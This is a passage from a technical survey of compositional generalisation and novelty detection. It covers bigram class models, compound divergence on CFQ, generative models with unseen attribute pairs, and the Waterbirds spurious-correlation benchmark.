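| Mix with single-word frequency | 0.84 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Two hidden classes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The two-class model gives "green ideas" some probability because it is too small to store the original table. A three-class model can reproduce the table exactly, and because that makes the training text more probable, the probability of "green ideas" goes back to 0. With real vocabularies, the model can have many more classes and still be much smaller than the table. For 10,000 words, a full table of pairs has 100 million entries, while a model with 16 classes needs about 320,000 numbers.

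Pereira trained a model of this kind with 16 classes on newspaper text and computed the probability of both of Chomsky's sentences. The grammatical order was about 200,000 times more probable than its reverse. Both sentences contain the same words, so neither rare vocabulary nor length can explain the difference, and both probabilities come from the same model. This model differs from a plain bigram model in representing the preceding word as a mixture of 16 classes instead of as the word itself.

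This result still comes from a single pair of sentences. Pereira gives neither the size of the newspaper text nor the ratio that a smoothed model without classes would have produced, so it's hard to tell how much of the 200,000 ratio is due to the classes. Peter Norvig later trained a model on the Google Books corpus that made "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 10,000 times more probable than its reversal, but much less probable than more ordinary sentences. A novelty detector with a fixed threshold might well flag both versions.

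A high ratio isn't a theory of grammar either. Lau, Clark and Lappin proposed in 2017 that string probabilities could support one, and Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues took up the dispute in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*. People don't depend on pair counts alone. Reali, Dale and Christiansen (2005) report in *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously Revisited* that people who had learned an artificial grammar could recognise grammatical sequences whose word pairs never appeared in training.

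Neural language models have since replaced the 16 classes with learned vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but they still give new pairs probability in broadly the same way. They predict similar continuations for words with similar vectors, so evidence about one word affects their predictions for the others.

### Atoms and compounds

Pereira's test has one new sentence and its reversal. To study new combinations systematically, researchers need many of them and some measure of how new they are. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) provide such a measure for compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of known components. They call the components atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. In their view, a good test has the same atoms in training and test, in similar proportions, but compounds that differ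 as much as possible.

In one example, a model trains on the questions "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" It is then tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?" The verbs, names and question patterns are all familiar, and only their combinations are new.

To compare training and test, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient, which measures how much two distributions P and Q overlap:

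C_α(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k^α · q_k^(1−α).

Here p_k is the share of item k in training, q_k is its share in the test, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no item in common. Divergence is 1 minus the coefficient, with a different α for atoms and compounds:

atom divergence D_A = 1 − C_0.5(training atoms ‖ test atoms)

compound divergence D_C = 1 − C_0.1(training compounds ‖ test compounds).

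Suppose the training data mostly pairs the question pattern "Who" with the verb "direct" and the pattern "Did" with the verb "produce", while the test data mostly pairs "Who" with "produce" and "Did" with "direct".

| Compound | Share in training | Share in test | p^0.1 × q^0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who + direct | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.062 |
| Who + produce | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.361 |
| Did + direct | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.361 |
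| Did + produce | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.062 |

The last column adds up to 0.847, so the compound divergence is 0.153. Each pattern and each verb has the same frequency in training as in the test, so the atom divergence is 0. If training had no exceptions and the test contained only the two missing pairs, the compound divergence would be 1.

If α had also been 0.5 for compounds, the divergence in the table would have been 0.4. Keysers and colleagues chose 0.1 because they thought it mattered more whether a compound occurs in training than whether its frequencies in training and test match. A few exceptions therefore lower the divergence sharply, much as a few waterbirds on land were enough to show which rule fits the data. In effect, atom divergence applies the separate frequencies from the bird example to a whole test set, and compound divergence does the same with the joint table.

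### From 19% to 95% on the same questions

Keysers and colleagues also built a data set for their measure, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). It contains 239,357 English questions, each with a matching query in SPARQL, a language for searching databases. One question is which costume designer of *E.T.* married the cinematographer of *Mannequin*. A computer program generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules it used for each. The atoms are the rules, and the compounds are the combinations in which the program applied them.

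They divided the data in two ways. A random split has atom and compound divergences of 0. A maximum compound divergence (MCD) split keeps the atom divergence at 0.02 or less and makes the compound divergence as high as possible, which was about 0.7. They then trained three kinds of neural network from scratch on about 96,000 questions and counted how often each produced the correct query.

| Network | Random split | MCD splits (average) |
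|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% |

On splits in between, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81 to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length between training and test questions accounted for 11 to 22%. Keysers and colleagues concluded that compound divergence seemed to capture the core difficulty these networks had with new combinations.

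Scores on a split can change even though its divergence is fixed. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) lists later results for T5-3B, a language model pretrained on general text and then trained further on CFQ. The model averaged 49.5% on the MCD splits, and 83.9% when the queries it had to produce were rewritten in an intermediate notation. The questions and the splits were the same in both cases.

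Drozdov and colleagues reached 95.0% with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, without further training. Their prompts had the model break each question into simpler ones and translate those first, using examples drawn from a pool of 1,000 training questions. They also replaced Freebase's identifiers with readable names, but this probably doesn't explain the gain, because T5-base, a smaller relative of T5-3B, scored within one or two points of its published results on data prepared the same way.

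Recent scores on CFQ aren't uniformly higher. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two small open models from 2024 on the task. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 81.1% on the MCD splits after training to imitate correct queries, and 83.9% after further training that gave partial credit for the right components and the right structure. The same further training raised Qwen-2.5-7B from 78.7% to 80.8%. They also used SCAN, an older benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. On a split that requires longer outputs than those in training, neither model got above 24%. Scores from models this small are a poor guide to how the strongest models of 2026 would do. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) reports that many specialised methods are near-perfect on SCAN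 and on COGS, a benchmark for turning sentences into logical formulas. But these methods need either extra training data or drastic changes to the network, and nobody has shown that the changes work at larger scale.

A high score from a pretrained model is also harder to interpret, because a combination missing from the benchmark's training set may have occurred in the model's pretraining text, as Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) point out in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. The compound divergence is then calculated against the wrong training data. Drozdov and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain their result, because plain examples in the prompt scored only 80.8% on 500 of the questions, while their method scored 94.4%.

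Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by showing a model all 16 input-output examples of a small task and asking for a program that reproduces them. Each input is a string of four letters with two possible values each, and each letter controls four of the 16 cells in the output grid. A program scores 100 if it has a separate short rule for each letter and 0 if it does no better than listing the examples.

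When each letter controlled a row of the grid, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7. It scored 57.1 when each letter controlled a square block, 27.3 for columns and 0.7 for cells chosen at random. The best score by any of the eleven models on random cells was 10.0. Shuffling the cells loses no information, and every version of the task has the same four independent parts. The models found the parts mostly when the layout put each part's cells next to each other in reading order. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may score higher.

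### Choosing the atoms

The divergences also depend on how we divide the data, as the four film questions show. Here, "Did Christopher Nolan … ?" counts as a single pattern.

| Atoms | Compounds | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern, verb, film | Pattern with verb | 0 | 1 |
| Pattern, verb, film | Pattern with film | 0 | 0 |
| Pattern-and-verb as one unit, film | Unit with film | 0.5 | 1 |

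"Who" goes with *Inception* and "Did" with *Goldfinger* in both training and test, so a measure based only on question patterns and films would find no new combinations. If "Who directed" is a single unit, as it might be for a system that cuts text into long chunks, then "Who produced" is an unfamiliar atom, and the test no longer meets the condition that its atoms be similar to those in training.

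Keysers and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on how the examples are broken down. They therefore wrote the CFQ rules to be few, meaningful and independent of context, and they count combinations of many shapes and sizes. Their breakdown is easier to defend than any in the table above, but it works because a program generated the questions from known rules, and ordinary text doesn't come with a record of the rules that produced it.

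People who apply the measure to ordinary text therefore have to make their own choices. *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation* (2023) defines compounds as grammatical links between two words. This choice was "based primarily on convenience", because longer compounds would have taken too much computation. The paper also leaves out the most and least frequent words, without testing how this affects the results. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) takes atoms and compounds from the target queries instead of the questions, and requires only that every atom occur at least once in training.

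Even with the atoms settled, a higher compound divergence doesn't always mean a harder test. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, trained small Transformers on 120 variants of SCAN. In one set of tests, the verb "jump" appeared in training only as a one-word command, and the models had to use it in longer ones. Adding up to 90 invented verbs to the training data raised accuracy from almost nothing to as much as 93%. It also raised the compound divergence, which had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy.

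This can follow from the formula. Suppose a test contains a single compound, which makes up a tenth of the training compounds. The divergence is 1 − 0.1^0.1 = 0.21. If more varied training data reduces that share to a hundredth, the divergence rises to 0.37, even though the test is the same. Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is "too vague" to serve as a general measure. That seems right for comparisons between training sets. The criticism applies less to the original use, because Keysers and colleagues held atom divergence near zero, whereas here it rose along with compound divergence.

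### When the training data leave the answer open

Compound divergence measures novelty, but a new combination is hard in principle only if the training data don't determine its meaning. In the COGS training sentences, for example, a noun phrase containing a prepositional phrase is always an object, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate." In the test sentences, such noun phrases are subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." A rule that interprets a noun phrase the same way in every position gives one answer. If the hypothesis class also contains rules that treat subjects differently, several answers fit the training data.

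Researchers disagree about which class to assume. Moisio and colleagues describe a definition by Geiger and colleagues (2019), under which a test is fair only if the training data covers every kind of argument that each grammatical function takes in the test. By that definition the COGS test is unfair, because the training data lacks subjects of this form. Moisio and colleagues think the definition is too strict, and their main evidence is an experiment with the training data.

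Transformers trained on sentences like the original ones got 1.7% of the test sentences right. Adding noun phrases with participles ("a dog eating a bone"), adjectives and relative clauses to the training data raised average accuracy to 55.4%, though it varied a great deal between training runs. Adding plurals, new verb tenses and two invented phrase structures as well raised it to 92.4%. The baseline included 60% more sentences of the old kinds, to match the size of the largest training set, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gain.

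The training data never contained a subject with a prepositional phrase inside it. The other phrases occurred as both subjects and objects, which presumably made a rule that ignores position easier to learn than one that depends on it. The joint count of the tested combination was zero throughout, so a novelty signal based on that count would have been equally high for the networks that got 1.7% right and for those that got 92.4% right.

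## Unseen pairs of attributes in images: whether a learned density covers them

If a pair of features never appears in the training images, its count is zero for every network trained on them, but its learned density also depends on the network. To find out whether a learned density covers a missing pair, researchers remove the images that contain it, train a model on the rest, and test how the model handles the pair.

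The contrast that Mahon and colleagues draw between joint and factored models marks the two extremes. Let q be the distribution that the model learns. For feature values x and y that each occur in training but never together:

joint distribution: q(x, y) ≈ 0

factored distribution: q(x, y) = q(x) · q(y) > 0.

For the duck in the meadow, these are the 0 and the 0.25 from the first example. A trained network can also assign a probability anywhere in between. Suppose it learns a mixture, with weight w on the product of the separate frequencies and 1 − w on the joint table. The duck then has probability 0.25w, and a waterbird on water has 0.5 − 0.25w. At w = 0.1 these are 0.025 and 0.475, the same values the joint table gave when 5% of the training pictures broke the pairing. So we cannot tell from this density whether the training data contained a few ducks in meadows or none.

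Training only weakly constrains w. At w = 0.1, each training picture has a surprise of 1.07 bits instead of 1, and even under the full product the surprise is only 2 bits. The Glow model in the house-number experiment needed about 10,600 bits for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Learning the pairing reduces the surprise by only one bit, which is tiny by comparison, so models that fit the data almost equally well can have very different values of w. The value a model ends up with depends largely on its design.

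### Reading features from a missing pair

Mahon and colleagues tested how well a small classifier could identify the shape and size of missing pairs from a network's internal representation. This test does not measure density directly. Most of the networks were variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a short list of numbers and can rebuild the image from that list. The table gives results for β-VAE, a version designed to keep those numbers independent. Scores are percentages, adjusted so that 0 is chance.

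| Data set | Shape, missing pairs | Size, missing pairs | Both, missing pairs | Both, random test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3dshapes (objects in coloured rooms) | 33.0 | 67.7 | 14.8 | 99.9 |
| dSprites (simple black-and-white shapes) | 0.0 | 61.6 | 0.0 | 89.4 |
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 89.0 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 91.3 |

With the new pairing, the classifier could still tell the shape but not the size on MPI3D, and the size but not the shape on dSprites.

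The classifier might cause the errors on missing pairs, if it learned that a missing pair's shape and size never occur together. Mahon and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a linear classifier, which cannot learn such a rule, and it usually did even worse. This doesn't fully rule out the classifier as the cause, because linear classifiers were also less accurate on ordinary test images. A comparison across models gives better evidence, because models did better on missing pairs when a single unit carried more of a feature's information, with a correlation of 0.85.

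### Ten combinations or a hundred

Earlier experiments examined the images that a model produces. They used types of model that diffusion models have since largely replaced, but they isolated the question well.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, built training sets in which they controlled which combinations appeared. Some sets showed discs coloured like pie charts, with five sizes, nine horizontal positions, nine vertical positions and five proportions of red. Each of these sets used between 10 and 400 of the roughly 2,000 possible combinations, chosen at random. Other sets showed three handwritten digits side by side, using 10 to 160 of the 1,000 possible numbers. Each training set had at least 100,000 images, enough to make the frequency of each combination clear, so a shortage of examples could not explain any new combinations a model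 generated.

They trained variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks. In a generative adversarial network, one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. They counted a combination as part of the learned distribution if its probability under the model was at least a tenth that of a typical training combination.

When trained on 10 to 20 combinations, the models reproduced those and almost nothing else, but with about 100 they also produced many new ones. In both cases they reproduced nearly all the training combinations. The results did not change when the number of images was halved or doubled, or when the network's size was changed from 3 million to 24 million parameters.

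In another experiment, with images of pairs of three-dimensional objects, one pair of shapes appeared in only a quarter of the possible colours during training. When the training set was drawn from a grid of 16 combinations, the model generated those shapes almost entirely in the colours it had seen them in. With a grid of 81, it generated them in all the colours about equally. Their total share of the generated images stayed roughly the same as in training, so the model had spread about the same probability over more colours.

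The joint table of bird type and background, the product of their separate frequencies, and every mixture of the two have the same single-feature frequencies. So if a model produces the right share of waterbirds and the right share of land backgrounds, that is no evidence about how often it produces waterbirds on land.

Zhao and colleagues add that producing new combinations is not always desirable, since some objects only come in certain colours. Factory inspection depends on rejecting new combinations.

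### Rare in the model, but available on request

If a model has learned labels along with images, researchers can test it on a pair of attributes it has not seen by measuring how often it produces the pair unprompted and by checking what it produces when given the labels. In a 2021 experiment, these two tests gave conflicting results.

Kelly, Zemel and Grathwohl (2021), in *Directly Training Joint Energy-Based Models for Conditional Synthesis and Calibrated Prediction*, trained an energy-based model on CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. Such a model gives every image x with labels y a score f(x, y), and its density is proportional to e^f. They left out faces with any of 11 pairs of attributes, including male with bangs, beard with brown hair, and old with blond hair. This removed 42,803 faces, about a fifth of the collection.

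When the model generated samples without specified labels, each pair of attributes missing from the training data appeared in less than 1% of them. Kelly and colleagues suspected that even those few were corrupted images or faces that the model had labelled wrongly. But when they fixed the labels to a missing pair, the model produced faces with both attributes, at lower quality than usual. They judged this mainly by eye.

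The mathematics allows both results. For fixed labels,

log p(x | y) = f(x, y) − C(y),

where C(y) doesn't depend on the image. The model's probability for the pair of labels is part of C(y), so it has no effect on which images the model produces for that pair. Success at generating a requested pair therefore doesn't show that the model's overall density for the pair is high.

### Diffusion models

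Most recent tests use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and produce a new image by starting from pure noise. These models usually take labels or text as input, so the tests examine images generated to match a request.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained diffusion models from scratch on small computer-drawn images. The training images covered 25%, 50% or 75% of the possible pairs of feature values, and the models were then asked to generate the rest. Every value occurred in at least one training pair, so only the compounds were new, as in a test with high compound divergence. The table shows how often the models generated one feature correctly in the missing pairs. On training pairs, accuracy was close to 100%.

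| Features paired | Feature scored | 25% of pairs in training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93.2 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9 | 54.6 | 100.0 |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6 | 73.8 | 100.0 |
| Colour and count | Count | 38.2 | 37.7 | 97.4 |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2 | 50.5 | 72.3 |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

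The same kind of network combined colour with shape after training on a quarter of the pairs, but failed to combine shape with count after training on three quarters of the pairs. Part of that failure came from how the images were drawn, because objects touched and merged in most of them.

With four shapes, eight colours and a fixed total of 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images, accuracy rose as the images covered more pairs, even though each pair then had fewer images. Adding images of the same pairs gave no consistent gain. In further runs, accuracy was near 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four colours, and 100% with six or more. Zhao and colleagues had found the same dependence on variety in older models.

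*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for scenes with several objects. Accuracy on missing combinations fell as more of them were left out, and it fell most for spatial relations. Larger data sets helped only a little. The paper notes that earlier successes came from single objects with continuous attributes, where the training images covered the combinations densely.

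New values were much harder than new pairs. After training on 75% of the pairs of position and size, the models of Sethi and colleagues drew the right size for 99.7% of the pairs missing from training, but in only 21.8% of cases when the requested size was outside the training range. Requesting a value outside the range for one feature could also reduce accuracy on another. In a model trained on size, position, shape and colour, a position outside the range cut accuracy on shape from 100% to 32% but left colour at 100%, so the network had separated position from colour but not from shape. A size outside the range did not affect accuracy on shape, position or colour.

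Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) find in *CoInD* that diffusion models trained to maximise likelihood learn dependencies between attributes even when all combinations occur equally often in the training data. The problem gets worse when some combinations are rare or missing. To address it, *CoInD* adds a term to the training objective that penalises violations of independence.

Part of the explanation may be which pixels a model uses. A diffusion model learns the score, the gradient of the log density, which shows how to change each pixel to make the image more probable. If a density is a product of factors, its score is a sum with one term for each factor. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, proves that a particular kind of compositional structure is equivalent to a score in which each pixel depends on only a few other pixels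 and a few of the labels. In tests on simple rendered scenes, the models that could handle longer combinations than those in training had such local scores, and the models that failed did not. Forcing a failing model's scores to be local made it succeed, which is stronger evidence than the correlation.

### Naming a pair that never occurred

In compositional zero-shot recognition, a model has to name the attribute and object in a photograph, such as "old dog", when the training data contain no example of that pair. *Attributes as Operators* (Nagarajan and Grauman, 2018) describes unseen pairs as "perfectly valid to encounter at test time". A low probability is no reason to reject the photograph, because the right response is to name the pair.

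One difficulty is that an attribute can look different on different objects, as "old" does on a church and a shoe. Nagarajan and Grauman represent each object by a vector o and each attribute by a matrix M, and place each pair at the product M·o. The model maps photographs into the same space and labels each one with the nearest pair. "Old dog" has a position even if the pair never occurred in training, because the matrix for "old" is learned from other old things and the vector for "dog" from other dogs.

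The test photographs usually mix seen and unseen pairs. Jing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing the Unseen*, argue that the task would be easier if a model could first classify each pair as seen or unseen. They say this is hard because unseen pairs are absent from training, so their distribution is unknown, and because their attributes and objects also appear in seen pairs, so the differences may be subtle.

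Their method, COMO, scores each candidate pair in two ways, once as a whole and once by scoring the attribute and the object separately. In effect, one score follows the joint description and the other the factored one. COMO then proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the highest whole-pair score that the photograph gets for any seen pair.
2. If that score is at or below a threshold, it classes the photograph as an unseen pair.
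3. It adds the two kinds of score, with different weights for seen and unseen pairs, and names the pair with the highest total.

To make the threshold work, COMO needs examples of unseen pairs during training. It creates them by adding the internal representation of an attribute from one image to that of an object from another, such as "wet" from wet ground and "cat" from a young cat. The whole-pair classifier learns to spread its probability evenly over the seen pairs when given one of these artificial examples. Word vectors help filter out implausible pairs.

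The standard measure is the area under a curve that plots accuracy on seen pairs against accuracy on unseen ones as evaluators vary a constant added to the scores of unseen pairs. This isn't the AUROC of a detector. On UT-Zappos, a collection of shoe photographs, COMO scored 43.7 and the best competing method scored 39.6. Its lead was much smaller on two broader collections, MIT-States (22.4 against 22.1) and C-GQA (11.4 against 11.0). The comparison included only methods that leave the image encoder unchanged.

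Variants of the method on UT-Zappos show how much the sorting step contributes.

| Version | Area |
|---|---|
| Whole-pair score only | 38.2 |
| Separate attribute and object scores only | 39.2 |
| Both scores, without sorting | 41.9 |
| COMO, which sorts and then weights the scores | 43.7 |
| The same, told which photographs show unseen pairs | 48.3 |

Perfect sorting would have added 6.4 points, but COMO's own sorting added only 1.8, which supports the claim that unseen pairs are hard to spot. Training with the artificial examples worked slightly better than training with unrelated real photographs (42.6) or generated images of the missing pairs (42.8).

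As with pretrained language models, the model may have already seen some of the "unseen" pairs during pretraining. COMO's best results use CLIP, which was pretrained on captioned images from the web, and those images probably include many of the missing pairs.

### The same training data, different answers

COMO's designers chose how to weigh the joint score against the factored one. In a generative model, the architecture, training objective and labels set that balance, often without anyone choosing it.

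Georgopoulos, Chrysos and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison of labelling schemes in *Multilinear Latent Conditioning for Generating Unseen Attribute Combinations*. They trained two variational autoencoders on handwritten digits coloured orange, purple or green, with every orange 2 removed, and then used each to generate orange 2s. One model had a single label for each combination. The other had separate labels for digit and colour, and computed a starting point for each combination from the two. A classifier recognised the digit in 11.5% of images from the model with combined labels, about chance, and in 95.1% from the model with separate ones. The failure with combined labels is hardly surprising, because a label that never occurs in training gives the model no information about its digit or colour. Digit accuracy with separate labels fell to 50.4% when 15 of the 30 combinations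 were missing, and to 15.8% when 20 were missing.

A variation shows that separate labels are not enough if they name the wrong features. Georgopoulos and colleagues coloured the digits red or blue and swapped the colour labels on the odd digits, so that "red" meant red for a 2 but blue for a 3. A model that only added the effects of the two labels couldn't produce the missing red 2, but one that also included an interaction between them could.

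Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) provide a sharper comparison in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, because both of their models received the same separate labels. The images showed circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. Training covered four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in one feature. The hardest request was for a small blue triangle, which differs from the large red circle in all three features and from the other three training combinations in two.

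DiT, a diffusion model, drew the small blue triangle correctly 96.9% of the time. MaskGIT, which divides an image into patches and picks each patch from a fixed list, did so 0.7% of the time. On combinations that were in the training set, DiT scored 97.3% and MaskGIT 85.6%. Changing MaskGIT's learning rate, depth, batch size and training time did not fix its failure on the triangle.

Farid and colleagues then changed one part of the design at a time. Replacing the choice from a fixed list with a prediction of continuous values made the decisive difference. They can only speculate about why, and the test was small, but the gap between the two kinds of model appeared in other settings too. On video from cars, with night-time turns missing from training, the continuous model did better, although neither did well.

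Accuracy also depended on the labels, even with the same network. When DiT received text descriptions instead of exact feature values, its accuracy on the small blue triangle fell from 96.9% to 48.4%. When some of the training descriptions left out a feature, accuracy fell to 1.6%. Models trained with incomplete labels often drew the nearest familiar combination, such as a large red triangle when asked for a large blue one.

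In these tests, a model that draws the requested triangle almost every time must assign most of its probability for those labels to such images, and a model that almost never draws it must assign them little. DiT and MaskGIT would therefore presumably assign different probabilities to a genuine picture of a small blue triangle with its labels, although they were trained on the same data. Farid and colleagues did not measure the densities. Kelly and colleagues' faces also show that a model can draw a pair on request while rarely producing it unprompted.

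Anyone who uses a learned density as a novelty signal therefore has to test the particular model on pairs withheld from its training data. The result may not carry over to another model, even one trained on the same images, or to another pair of features in the same model, as the results for shape with colour and shape with count showed.

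## A waterbird on land: what an image classifier and its novelty detectors report

The duck in the meadow has a counterpart in Waterbirds, a benchmark made from real photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) to study classifiers that rely on a photograph's background rather than the object. They started with bird photographs labeled with each bird's species and exact outline. They classed seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as "waterbirds" and all other species as "landbirds". They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird went onto the matching background and 5% onto the other. In the test set, each kind was split evenly between the two backgrounds.

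### Rare, but not absent

The training set has 4,795 images. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) give the size of each group in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*.

| | Water | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 | 1,113 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 | 3,682 |
| Total | 1,241 | 3,554 | 4,795 |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same four numbers in a different order, which would make 184 the number of waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the images, give 56, which matches the table.

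Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%. Waterbirds appear in 23.2% of the images and land backgrounds in 74.1%, so if bird type and background were independent, about 825 images (17.2%) would show a waterbird on land. The combination is rare but present because bird type and background are not perfectly correlated.

| Representation | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
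|---|---|---|
| Bird and background jointly | 1.2% | 22.0% |
| Bird and background separately, frequencies multiplied | 17.2% | 6.0% |
| Background alone | 74.1% | 25.9% |
| Whether bird matches background | 5.0% | 95.0% |

In the four-cell example, multiplying the separate frequencies gave every pair the same probability. Here landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, which makes land the more common background. A detector that multiplies the separate frequencies would therefore flag a gull over the ocean before a gull in a forest, even though the gull in a forest is the rarer combination.

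Dividing the joint probability by the product of the separate ones corrects this, as it did for the card payments. The ratio is 0.068 for a waterbird on land and 3.7 for a waterbird on water. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, give a formal definition of the reference distribution in this ratio, which they call the nuisance-randomized distribution:

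p⊥(x, y, z) = p(x | y, z) · p_tr(z) · p(y).

Here x is the image, y its label and z the background (the "nuisance"), and p_tr denotes frequency in training. In this distribution, images of each label-background pair look as they did in training, but label and background are independent. Puli and colleagues can approximate it by giving each training image the weight p(y)/p_tr(y | z). For a waterbird on land the weight is 0.232/0.0158 = 14.7, which is 1 divided by the ratio of 0.068. The same number can therefore be used to flag a pair as unusual or to give it more weight in training. Puli and colleagues use it for training, but both uses require someone to specify the nuisance.

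### An ordinary classifier

Applied to these counts, the four rules from the first example make very different numbers of mistakes.

| Rule | Training images it gets wrong | Its label for a waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the bird | 0 | waterbird |
| "Waterbird" only if both bird and background suggest it | 56 (1.2%) | landbird |
| "Waterbird" if either suggests it | 184 (3.8%) | waterbird |
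| Follow the background | 240 (5.0%) | landbird |

A learner that tolerates an error of 1.2% can therefore mislabel every waterbird on land.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, starting from a version already trained on the ImageNet photo collection. It learned to label every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions. On new images its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was only 60.0%. The average is still high because they weighted each group by its share of the training set.

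Only the bird rule fit the four-cell table perfectly. A large network has many more rules available, such as following the background most of the time and memorising the exceptions. That would explain why it fits the 56 images perfectly but still fails on new ones like them. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large weights, so that the network could no longer fit everything, it no longer fit many of the exceptions. Average training accuracy was still 97.6%, but accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing.

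With the same penalty, a method called group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst test group. It minimises the loss on whichever group is doing worst, so each training image needs a group label.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports that an ordinary classifier does worst on waterbirds on land, with an accuracy of 72.86%. Some of these errors come from wrong labels in the benchmark. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three of the species labelled as waterbirds are really landbirds. A test image of one of these species in a forest shows a landbird on land, the most common combination in the data. The benchmark counts it as a waterbird on land, so a classifier that correctly answers "landbird" is marked wrong.

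### The bird is still in the features

Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network scores low on this group mostly because it relies on the background, even though it has learned to recognise the birds. In an image classifier, the layers before the last turn the image into a list of features, and the last layer adds up those features with different weights to score each label. They kept the features of an ordinary trained network and replaced its last layer with one trained on a small held-out set with equal numbers from all four groups. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Since the features did not change, they must already have contained enough information to recognise a waterbird in a forest.

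Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on sets with different degrees of correlation, then tested them on birds against a plain grey background. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

| Training birds on the matching background | Test images with backgrounds | Birds on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

With a complete correlation, the network got most images in its worst group wrong but still recognised birds on a grey background about as well as a network trained on balanced data. A network's score for a composite image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. In a waterbird on land, these two contributions have opposite signs, and the larger one determines the label.

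The networks were trained on ImageNet before Waterbirds, which presumably helped them recognize birds. On other datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results without pretraining. One of these datasets had images with an easy picture (a handwritten 0 or 1) above a harder one. When the two halves were completely correlated in training, networks scored 0% on mismatched images, but a new last layer could often classify them by the harder half. It did much worse when the harder half was a photograph of a car or truck.

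Retraining the last layer also requires images in which the bird and background don't match. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 mismatched images from training, there was no balanced set for last-layer retraining. Its accuracy on the worst group was 15.1%, compared with 33.4% for the ordinary classifier. Features that contain both bird and background allow classification by either one, and the training images fit both rules.

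This means the network's features probably contain the information needed to notice the odd pairing, so the classifier's mistakes on waterbirds on land are not evidence against a detector that uses those features. But the detector's score is no guide to those mistakes either. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the last layer, the error rate on the worst group fell from about 25% to 7%, yet a detector that uses only the features would give a waterbird on land the same novelty score before and after the change.

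### Confidence as a warning

The simplest warning uses the classifier's own confidence. In selective classification, the model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five data sets, including Waterbirds. For two labels, they define confidence as

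c = ½ log( p / (1 − p) ),

where p is the probability the model gives its chosen label. A model that is completely undecided has p = 0.5 and c = 0.

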